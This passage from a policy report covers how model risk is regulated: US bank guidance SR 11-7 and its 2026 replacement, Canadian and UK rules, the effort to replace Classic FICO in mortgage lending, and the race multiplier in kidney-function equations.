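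The future of the random audits is also uncertain. As of December 2024, the IRS still ran them every year, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024). The service, an independent office inside the IRS, said the audits turned taxpayers into "guinea pigs" and proposed paying those whose returns needed no correction. The payments would raise the cost of the data but might make the audits easier to defend than they were in 1995.

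The same division handled the random audits and the DIF audits, so the pause in 2025 may have stopped new random audits too. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with too little data to retrain models when tax law changes. Data from the 1988 survey took about four years to reach the DIF formulas, as did data from the 2001 survey, so a gap in 2025 would mostly damage the selection of returns towards the end of the decade.

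## Bank supervisors' rules for checking models

When the IRS declined to study whether its audit scores matched the tax its audits collected, American bank supervisors had for years been telling banks to make that kind of check on every model they used. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, on 4 April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with looser guidance.

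The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores and forecasts of losses in a recession. A model could harm a bank if it was wrong, or if it was correct but misused, for example on a new type of loan.

### The 2011 guidance

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) says this requires the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a model's launch has the wrong incentive, and one whose reports can be ignored has no influence. Banks were therefore expected to use validators who had not built or used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the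 testing if an independent person reviewed it.

The agencies did not trust users to find the errors, because people rarely question a result that benefits them. EuroSCORE's results benefited nearly every surgeon, although surgeons were also the first to report the problem.

Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, the data and the developers' judgements make sense for the intended use.
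- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the inputs are still accurate and the program still calculates what it should. This is the kind of check that could have found the missing codes in SystmOne. It also included studying overrides, the cases where staff ignored the model, since frequent or successful overrides suggest that it needs rebuilding.
- **Outcomes analysis:** whether the predictions came true. This is the kind of check that exposed EuroSCORE's drift.

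Outcomes analysis included back-testing, in which a bank compares forecasts with results from a period that the developers did not use. The bank works out the range of results that chance alone could produce and investigates anything outside it. For example, a bank that makes 2,000 loans a year, each with a predicted default risk of 5%, expects 100 defaults a year. If defaults are independent, the number should be between 81 and 119 in 19 years out of 20. If the bank has 112, 114 and 115 defaults in three successive years, a reviewer who checks each year separately will find no problem. But the three-year total of 341 is above the expected range of 267 to 333, so the score is probably underestimating risk.

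A recession hits many borrowers at once, so defaults are not independent. The true range is therefore wider than it would be if they were, and a bank needs more evidence before it can conclude that the score is at fault. The agencies acknowledged that back-testing can give ambiguous results. For models that forecast many years ahead, they also asked for early-warning measures that start soon after launch, similar to long-term care insurers' early lapse counts.

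Banks were to review each model at least once a year, but the review only had to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. A reviewer could confirm last year's validation. Banks were to carry out full validation at "some fixed interval" that they chose. The agencies considered validation especially important in good economic times, when estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic.

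Each bank was also to keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it had recently retired. The inventory was to record who was responsible for each model, its inputs and outputs, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid, which amounts to an expiry date. If EuroSCORE's developers had given their score an expiry date in 1999, hospitals would have known when to ask for a replacement.

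Banks had to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, its assumptions and its weaknesses. The agencies observed that the people who know a model best may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. The IRS would have needed such documentation to explain its 2001 rules to GAO.

The same principles applied to models from outside suppliers. A supplier might refuse to reveal its code, so the bank was to test how the output responded to changes in the inputs, compare it with other estimates, and check it against the bank's own outcomes. The bank also needed a contingency plan in case the supplier closed or stopped supporting the product.

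### The replacement of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but weakens or drops most of the specific duties.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
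| Models | Any method that fits the definition | Only "complex" ones |
| Checks on models in use | A review at least once a year | Timing varies with the model and practical constraints |
| Validators | Generally people who did not build or use the model | People independent enough to be objective, however the bank organises them |
| Results persistently outside the bank's limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | It "may be warranted" |
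| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for a newcomer | "Adequate" |
| Bought-in models | Validation, and a plan for losing the supplier | Validation, with no mention of such a plan |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The new guidance still applies to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models or do unusual business. It excludes generative AI systems, which produce text and other content, and agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence, but it covers other machine-learning models as it would any other model.

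The narrower definition also leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In 2011 the agencies had warned that spreadsheets staff build for themselves are particularly prone to error. A bank with rules like those in the IRS's Dependent Database could now treat most of them as outside the guidance.

The agencies also state, citing their existing regulations, that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. An examiner who finds that a bank has not checked a credit score for four years can therefore no longer criticise the missed check alone, and must find a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. If the score becomes less accurate without anyone noticing,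 the examiner may not have this evidence until the loans have gone bad.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models and the handbook booklet they used for models in general. The 1997 guidance predated SR 11-7 by 14 years and had an appendix on the legal and financial risks of credit scores. The OCC gave no separate reason for withdrawing it and published no replacement specific to credit scores. Other rules govern which scores mortgage lenders may use.

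### Was the yearly review a burden?

The agencies attributed the change to 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted banks to match their effort to each model's risk, which depends on its complexity, its purpose and the size of the business it affects.

An invented bank with 400 models and 2,000 days of validators' time a year could give each model five days. If 40 of the models determine most of its lending, it might do better to spend 30 days on each of those, leaving about two days for each of the other 360. Requiring validators to repeat a thorough check of each minor model every year would leave them less time for the models that could make the bank fail.

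However, the 2011 guidance did not require a thorough check every year. It called for validation in proportion to a model's importance, and two days would be enough to confirm that a minor model still worked. Practice may have been stricter than the text. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to" require them to validate models annually, which suggests that some bankers or examiners had read it that way. The clarification corrected that misreading and kept the yearly review for larger banks, so it is less clear why the agencies then needed to drop the review altogether.

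One advantage of a yearly review over a schedule based on risk is that somebody checks the model even when nobody is worried about it. The US veterans' score held steady for three years before it drifted. With a score like that, a bank that set its own schedule could reasonably respond to the clean results by checking less often, just before a check would have been useful. The 2026 guidance suggests monitoring even the models a bank considers immaterial, but the bank decides which those are and how closely to monitor them.

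American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article from June 2026, takes a more favourable view of the new guidance. It argues that the old guidance addressed the danger of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the danger of not using models at all. On this view, a bank that keeps a crude old method because validating a better one costs too much is also taking a risk. This is a good reason to make new models easier to approve, but not to check old ones less often, since banks need those checks to discover when a score has deteriorated and should be replaced.

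### AI outside the guidance

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to rely on their own risk management for these systems in the meantime. In its bulletin, the OCC promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

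The exclusion drew objections because banks had the most questions about the excluded systems. In the trade newspaper American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the answers themselves, especially for AI agents. In September a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system and asked it to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

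Examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for a rule, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September the umbrella group of state bank regulators published questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and a way of grading AI systems by risk. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Most American banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the states' questions apply to many banks for which the new federal guidance has little relevance.

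That autumn the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", a term from an October 2026 executive order. The term covers what the government previously called artificial intelligence, along with its potential, and is not limited to systems that outperform people. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring, documentation, independent challenge and supplier risks. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at.

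The OCC's framework grades a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance's definition of a model would probably exclude that agent. The OCC's newer approach is better for systems that stay in place for decades, because the harm from a forgotten rule depends on what the bank lets the rule do.

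*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. That month, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal agencies to abandon recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed as AI risks grow (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Closer scrutiny will achieve less if banks can ignore examiners' concerns without consequence.

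### Canada plans for retirement

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is broadening its rules. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The previous version, *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017), applied only to institutions that take deposits.

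OSFI treats decommissioning as a stage in a model's life, alongside design, review, deployment and monitoring. A firm might retire a model that has repeatedly breached its performance limits, that staff override too often, or that relies on obsolete data or methods. The firm should then tell everyone affected and keep the old model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. It should also work out any extra steps needed for a supplier's model, and watch for effects on whatever used the retired model's output.

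Suppose a Canadian bank replaces a credit score it has used for 15 years. Within a year, 3% of customers who score 640 on the old system default, compared with 5% of those who score 640 on the new one. The lending department raises its cut-off to account for the change. But the program that estimates the bank's losses looks up the default rate for each score, and its table still lists 3% for 640. For $200 million of loans at that score, it estimates that $6 million will default, when the right figure is $10 million. The program raises no error, because 640 is a valid score under both systems.

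OSFI's steps give the bank several chances to catch this. The inventory must list a model's dependencies, so whoever retires the old score can see that the loss program uses it and warn that program's owner. If the warning fails, monitoring the downstream effects should show losses rising above the estimates. The old score, still available as a benchmark, would then help show that the customers had not become riskier. These steps work only if the inventory is correct. Its list of dependencies is easiest to compile while the people who connected the programs still work at the bank.

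The guideline bases the frequency of reviews on a model's risk rating rather than requiring one at least every year. A breach of performance limits, drift or a major change in the data should also prompt a review. The inventory must show the dates of the last and next reviews for every model with more than negligible risk. This lets firms check minor models less often while still holding them to a set date, and it would have been a sensible compromise for the American agencies too.

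OSFI leaves the firm to decide how long to keep a retired model. Ten years might be reasonable for a score used for 25-year mortgages, while a few months might be enough for one that picks customers for a mailing. India's central bank, the RBI, also defines decommissioning in its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*.

### Britain names a senior manager

The UK's rules stay closer to the American guidance of 2011. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and the principles took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, though other banks may follow them voluntarily.

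Each firm must make a specific senior manager accountable for its management of models and write this into the manager's formal responsibilities. This partly addresses the problem of unclear ownership. When the manager leaves, the firm must reassign the job. Individual models also need documented owners, who must make sure someone monitors the models' performance.

The inventory includes every decommissioned model, however old. The authority gives two reasons for this. Knowing why a model was retired can help the developers of later ones, and the bank can use the old model as a challenger, an alternative against which it tests its current model. Documentation has to be detailed enough for an independent expert to reproduce the model's weights and results. This is stricter than the 2011 American standard, which was that a newcomer should be able to understand the model.

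How often a bank revalidates a model depends on the model's tier, a grade based on importance and complexity. Separately, the bank must every year assess its whole system for managing models against the principles and report the findings to its board. A bank could therefore do well in its yearly assessment while a minor scoring model has gone untested for three years, if the bank's policy allows it.

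The British principles also cover self-updating models and manual corrections in more detail than the American texts do. Some models now update their own weights as new data arrive, and each update can be too small to trigger a check. The authority tells firms to test the accumulated change by comparing the model's output before and after the updates with actual outcomes. Banks often correct a poor model by hand, for instance by adding 10% to its loss estimate. Under the principles, firms should decide in advance when to remove such an adjustment, and treat repeated use of the same one as a possible sign that the model needs recalibration or redevelopment.

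Firms should also consider applying the relevant principles to fixed rules that don't count as models, if those rules are complex and have a material effect on business decisions. The official summary of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) says that the principles apply regardless of technology, so generative AI gets no general exemption. In April 2026, the same month as the American change, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) made only a small amendment to SS1/23, clarifying that a bank's permission to use its own capital models does not depend on meeting its expectations.

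### Did the checks catch failing models?

There seems to be no published study of whether yearly reviews caught failing models. Banks keep their validation reports private, and even in Britain they don't routinely send their self-assessments to the regulator, though it can ask for them.

The available evidence from practice is mostly opinion. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority discussed AI models with 21 firms in October 2025 and presented the main risks it had identified (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), firms supported the regulator's approach and said that it left room to innovate within clear limits. This shows that the firms accept the rules, but not that following them exposes bad models, and firms have a reason to be polite to their own supervisor.

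A better measure could build on the 2011 guidance, which suggested judging validators' influence by how often a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of their work. A supervisor could collect these figures from every large bank and break them down by the importance of the model. If reviews of minor models almost never led to a recalibration, a restriction or a retirement, the yearly schedule was probably wasting effort, but if minor models failed about as often as major ones, abandoning it was a mistake. The American agencies had 15 years of reviews to count. They cited their supervisory experience when they dropped the yearly review, but the new guidance includes no figures from it.

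## Classic FICO, a credit score that is hard to replace

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), not bank supervisors, largely determines which credit score most American mortgage lenders use. FHFA, which now also calls itself U.S. Federal Housing, regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into bonds and guarantee investors against default. Both companies have required a score called Classic FICO since the late 1990s. FHFA has been working on a replacement since 2014.

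A FICO score is a number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay, with higher scores indicating lower risk. Fair Isaac Corporation, known as FICO, develops the scoring software. The software uses records of loans, card balances and late payments held by three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Because the bureaus' records differ, one person usually has three scores.

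Classic FICO is a collective name for three old versions of the FICO score, one for each credit bureau. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) lists Beacon 5.0 at Equifax, Fair Isaac Risk Model V2 at Experian and FICO Risk Score Classic 04 at TransUnion. American Banker's *FHFA seeks input on Fannie and Freddie's credit score models* reported in December 2017 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relied on the classic model for 12 years. If that refers to the current versions, they are at least 21 years old, and their weights predate the 2008 financial crisis. FICO has since released newer scores. Mortgages account for only 3% to 5% of the use of credit scores in lending, according to FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017).

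Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac need one credit score for each loan. They take the middle of a borrower's three scores and, if several people borrow together, the lowest of those middle scores. If one partner in a couple has scores of 698, 712 and 731 and the other has 640, 655 and 671, their loan score is 655.

Because a Classic FICO score isn't itself a probability, each lender or investor works out from recent loans how often borrowers with a score of, say, 655 default, and can revise the figure when defaults rise or fall. This recalibration, which EuroSCORE's users mostly neglected, helps explain how such an old score has lasted. But users can't improve how the score ranks borrowers, for example by including rent payments, which it ignores.

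### What a change of score would break

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders an upfront fee on each loan, set using a table based on the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and other features. As in the example of the Canadian bank, the same number may mean a different risk on a new scale, so the companies need a new table or a conversion rule. If they set the fees too low, they lose money on their guarantees.

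The companies also have programs that assess whether a loan is good enough to buy. Freddie Mac's program, Loan Product Advisor, uses the score as an input, so Freddie Mac has to adjust and test the program for a new score. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter analyses the credit report itself and, as of November 2026, requires no minimum score. For loans that staff assess by hand, Fannie Mae generally requires at least 620, or 640 if the interest rate is adjustable.

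Firms called resellers merge the three bureaus' credit reports into one for lenders, and FHFA expected them to have to change their software. The loan data format needed work too. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026) explains that the two companies published a specification in September 2023 that allowed several score models per loan, then left that feature out of the 2026 launch. Lenders still send one score, and add a code if it isn't Classic FICO.

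Lenders often set higher minimum scores than the companies do, and some have their own approval software. A lender that also makes loans for other buyers might have to run two processes with different scores. Banks have the additional work of checking the new score under their supervisors' guidance on models, while other mortgage lenders don't face the same supervision.

Mortgages for more than 80% of a home's value usually need private mortgage insurance, and the insurers also use Classic FICO. Replacing it therefore means changing both the insurers' systems and the financial requirements that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set for them.

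Bond investors may have to adjust the most. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish the credit scores for the loans behind their bonds, and investors use them to forecast defaults. A forecast built on 20 years of Classic FICO scores can't simply switch to a different score. In June 2026, *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reported that the market was preparing comparisons with Classic FICO and interim rating policies to use until more data arrived.

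A lender that prefers a newer credit score can't use it for a loan it wants to sell until the buyer, the insurer and the investors accept the score, whereas a weather service can switch models on a date it chooses. In July 2025, FHFA announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0. According to Inman's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are not accepting VantageScore 4.0* (2025), the Mortgage Bankers Association was still asking about minimum scores, fee tables, insurance prices and whether investors would accept the new score. The first lenders got access nine months after the announcement.

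### Twelve years of plans

FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Work on updating the score begins |
| December 2017 | FHFA asks the industry for its views |
| 2018 | The Credit Score Competition Act requires FHFA to set up an approval process |
| August 2019 | FHFA issues the approval rule |
| November 2020 | FHFA approves Classic FICO for continued use |
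| October 2022 | FHFA approves two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T |
| January 2025 | FHFA drops its target of late 2025 for the switch |
| April 2026 | Selected lenders may use VantageScore 4.0 |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use it |
| November 2026 | FHFA sets a target of September 2028 for retiring Classic FICO |

Under the 2019 rule, a score's developer applies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test the score for accuracy, reliability and integrity, and FHFA decides whether to approve it. Classic FICO also had to go through this process, and it was approved in 2020. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* calls that approval an "incremental step" until further updates. The approval let both companies keep using the old score, but it didn't show that the score was the best one available.

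The candidates to replace Classic FICO changed during the review. In 2017 FHFA was considering FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0, and by 2022 their developers had moved on to FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. In July 2026 only selected lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, but its developer was already rolling out version 5.0 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*). A process that takes years to approve each version will keep approving scores that their developers have already replaced.

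FHFA also changed its requirements. Its 2022 plan required lenders to deliver both new scores with every loan. Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025) reports that a timeline from October 2023 scheduled both the mandatory switch and the end of Classic FICO for the fourth quarter of 2025. In January 2025 FHFA replaced that date with "to be determined", citing industry feedback. Six months later it announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for an interim period.

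MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reported 21 approved lenders in April 2026, and the trial had 50 when it ended in September. FHFA called VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T the first new score models for mortgages in decades, but FICO 10T was approved and still could not be used for loans sold to either company.

### How much better are the new scores?

VantageScore 4.0 comes from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. Like FICO 10T, it uses rent payments when a bureau has them. Both scores also use "trended" data, which covers 24 months of a borrower's accounts, while Classic FICO uses a snapshot. Suppose two people each owe $5,000 on their credit cards, but two years ago one owed $9,000 and the other owed $1,000. A snapshot shows the same card balance for both, while trended data shows that the first has been paying down debt and the second has been borrowing more.

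In the first official test of possible replacements for Classic FICO, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac separately compared it with FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. They measured accuracy on loans they had bought, and simulated whether their software would accept more loans with a different score. FHFA concluded in 2017 that a new score would bring "only marginal benefits". Whichever score a lender used, the companies' software predicted defaults more precisely than any of the scores alone, because it also used information such as income and assets.

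Testing on purchased loans probably favoured the newer scores. Lenders had already used Classic FICO to reject applicants, so the remaining borrowers varied less in their Classic FICO scores, which made the score look less predictive. The same thing happened with the IRS's audit score. A competing score that lenders had not used to select the borrowers would be less affected. If the newer scores showed only a marginal gain even with this advantage, the true gain was probably small.

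Neither approved score was in that test, and both use trended data, so they differ more from Classic FICO. FHFA reports that both exceeded the required thresholds in the tests before October 2022 and that they predict default better than Classic FICO, but its account includes no figures.

The numbers come mainly from companies that sell scores. DS News reported in 2022 that FICO estimated its new score could reduce mortgage defaults by 17%. The gain for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would probably be smaller, because their programs already use trended data and rent payments when available. VantageScore says its model uses 400% more data than older scores, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy.

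Glowacki and Huff (2026), who work for Milliman, compared the two new scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*. They used six snapshots of credit bureau data to measure how well each score separated borrowers who were more likely to default from those who were less likely. FICO 10T did better on every measure and for every type of mortgage. This is evidence for FICO 10T over VantageScore 4.0, but FICO commissioned the report, which doesn't show how much either score improves on Classic FICO.

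### Scoring old loans again

Nobody knows from experience how often people with a VantageScore of 700 will default on mortgages taken out today. The alternative to waiting for the outcomes is back-scoring, which uses archived credit records to calculate the score a past borrower would have had when the loan was made, then checks whether that borrower defaulted.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer finds that 2% of past borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 700 defaulted, as did 2% of those with a back-calculated score of 720 on the new model. The insurer can treat a new 720 like an old 700. Without the back-calculated scores, it would have to guess, and a careful insurer would charge extra for the uncertainty. Bond investors and lenders can do the same calculation for their own forecasts and minimum scores.

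Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said the timing of the new scores depended partly on publishing those scores for past loans. In July 2024 they released VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans they had acquired between April 2013 and March 2023. The FICO 10T data took longer because the companies first needed an agreement with FICO. They reached one in December 2025, more than three years after FHFA approved the score. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) called the missing data the final obstacle.

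The companies published the FICO 10T scores on 1 July 2026, for loans up to September 2025. The delay helps explain why VantageScore reached the market first. FHFA could have avoided the delay by requiring back-scored data before approving a score, so that users had the evidence they needed from the start.

Back-scored data starts in April 2013, the earliest date for which all three bureaus have reliable trended data. It can't show how the new scores would have performed on loans made before the 2008 housing crash, the kind of event investors fear most. It also covers only loans that the companies bought, so it leaves out the rejected applicants whom the new scores are supposed to help.

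### Picking the more flattering score

FHFA lets lenders choose which score to use for each loan. They can get both scores through the companies' underwriting programs, compare them and deliver the one that gets the lower fee. Critics object that lenders will tend to deliver whichever score is too high.

This happens even if both scores are equally good. Suppose a borrower's true creditworthiness corresponds to 700, and each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently of the other. At least one score will be 720 three times out of four. A lender that always delivers the higher score will deliver 720 in those cases and 680 in the rest, for an average of 710, which is ten points too high even though neither score is biased. More borrowers will default than the fee table assumes, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will cover the losses.

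The gap between a real borrower's two scores can be much larger. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) quotes Desmond Smith, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, on borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, who pay a lower fee when their lender uses VantageScore. Smith thought there might be thousands of these borrowers. Ali Ault, a loan originator, said people with long credit histories tend to score lower on VantageScore. Lenders can keep using Classic FICO for them.

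Price is part of the case for giving lenders a choice of credit scores. For decades, lenders selling to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no alternative to FICO. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, says the company has raised its price per score by 1,800% since 2020. Competition may already be restraining prices. According to *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026), FICO promised in October to hold its wholesale mortgage price at $10 for lenders and brokers in one of its programmes.

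FHFA also requires a lender to use the same model for everyone on a loan and to request that model's score from all three bureaus, so the lender can't combine one borrower's VantageScore with another's Classic FICO. Fannie Mae's program doesn't depend on the score to judge risk, so an inflated score there mostly lowers the fee and doesn't turn a refusal into an approval. Lenders must mark VantageScore loans with a code, so the companies can later compare defaults on both kinds of loan and correct the fees.

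The most direct protection was in the fees. At the April launch the two scores had separate pricing, and lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. A borrower who scored 700 on Classic FICO and 715 on VantageScore gained nothing from switching, because the 715 counted as 695.

On 30 September 2026 the companies announced that they would align the fees. For loans sold or securitised from 1 October, a 708 carries the same fee on either score. Pulte said that having two tables made "zero sense", and FHFA described the change as a consistent approach that kept appropriate risk management in place. A single table prevents the fees from favouring one vendor, but it is accurate only if the same number represents the same risk on both scales. Even then, it doesn't correct for lenders picking the higher score. Separate tables were the best answer to the objection,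 and the change removed them. FHFA has promised further safeguards "as appropriate" without saying what they are.

*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports company figures showing that VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to over 20% in October. The value of those loans rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion while the whole market shrank by 29%. Lower fees are one likely reason, but some of the rise may reflect a delay, because all lenders had gained access only in early September and a loan takes weeks to go from application to sale. The figures can't be used to separate the two effects. Rocket Mortgage, a large lender, made VantageScore its preferred score for eligible loans to its own customers, and said that borrowers who saved money with it saved an average of $1,600 at closing.

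Some of that saving may be deserved. If a borrower with scores of 642 and 708 is as likely to repay as other people with 708, Classic FICO was making their loan too expensive. Researchers can check this with the published data by taking past loans on which the two scores differed by 50 points or more and seeing which score better predicted the actual default rate. This would test the scores but not how lenders behave once they can choose between them, because lenders had no choice on those loans.

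The 2022 plan would have solved the problem, because a lender that must deliver both scores can't hide the less favorable one, but it would have meant paying for two sets of scores on every loan. A cheaper version would require both scores only for a random sample of loans, so the companies could measure how much lenders' choices raise the average score and adjust the fee table accordingly.

### A retirement date, for now

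On 2 October 2026, FHFA's website still listed Classic FICO's retirement as expected, with no date announced. The agency published a date on 24 November. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, describes a trial of FICO 10T in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO would end. Lenders would then choose between FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, so the problem of flattering scores would remain.

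The dates are targets, and FHFA has already missed one for retiring Classic FICO. More of the preparation is complete this time, because the FICO 10T data is public and the industry has been through one change of score. The Federal Housing Administration, a separate agency that insures mortgages, will accept both newer scores from 1 January 2027, which will give some lenders practice with FICO 10T before the trial begins. The Mortgage Bankers Association wants to speed up the timetable.

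Retiring Classic FICO will end its use for new loans, but the old scores will remain in the records of existing ones. A 30-year mortgage sold to Fannie Mae in August 2028 could still be part of a bond in 2058, with a Classic FICO score as its original credit score. Investors will need a way to convert between the old and new scores, and someone who understands it, for as long as they hold such loans.

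## Kidney function equations, withdrawing a formula and correcting past decisions

Classic FICO has an owner and a single regulator that can set a date for mortgage lenders to stop using it, but the equations that estimate kidney function have neither. Researchers publish these equations in journals, and thousands of laboratories program them into their own computers.

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter waste out of the blood. Doctors can't easily measure it, so laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys slow down. An equation then estimates the GFR (eGFR) from the creatinine level and the patient's age and sex. An eGFR below 60 can lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. In the United States, an eGFR of 20 or less lets a patient start accumulating waiting time for a transplant, which largely determines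 who gets the next kidney.

### The race multiplier

The first widely used equation came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study in 1999. Researchers reissued it in 2006 for standardised creatinine tests. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate successor in 2009. Both equations raised the result for Black patients, MDRD by 21% and CKD-EPI by 16%, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026).

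The multiplier came from the study data. According to Clinical Laboratory News, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants of the same age, sex and measured filtration rate. Researchers at the time attributed this to muscle mass or diet. Black people made up 12% of MDRD participants and 31% of CKD-EPI participants.

Suppose a Black patient's creatinine, age and sex give an estimate of 18. The 2009 equation multiplies this by 1.16 to get 20.9, which is above the threshold of 20, so the patient's waiting time doesn't start. A white patient with the same creatinine, age and sex gets 18 and starts waiting. The Black patient's unadjusted estimate has to fall to about 17.2 first, because 17.2 × 1.16 is 20. If the estimate falls by two points a year, going from 20 to 17.2 takes about 1.4 years.

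### Removing race

Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Participants reached the transplant threshold sooner when their kidney function was estimated without the race multiplier. The common estimates also matched their directly measured kidney function poorly.

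Specialists disagreed about what to do. MDedge quotes Dr Eneanya, a critic of the multiplier, as saying "it was never designed to oppress patients, but that's where we are." Levey and co-authors proposed keeping the estimates accurate while telling patients how the equation used race and letting them decline to be classified. Some laboratories deleted the multiplier without waiting for agreement. Miller, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) point out in *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations* that this lowered the estimates for Black patients only, which could bring them earlier treatment but also doses of chemotherapy or antibiotics that were too small.

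In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. In 2021 it recommended a new CKD-EPI equation. The equation's developers had refitted the 2009 one on its original data with race left out, so the new weights spread the difference across everybody. Miller and colleagues calculated what this does to typical results:

| Patient and creatinine level (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, Black | 2009 equation, not Black | 2021 equation |
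|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 50, 1.5 | 62 | 54 | 56 |
| Woman aged 80, 1.0 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Woman aged 80, 2.0 | 27 | 23 | 25 |

All the Black patients lose points, and two of them drop below 60 without any change in their kidneys. The patients who are not Black gain a few points, which can delay a diagnosis for someone close to 60.

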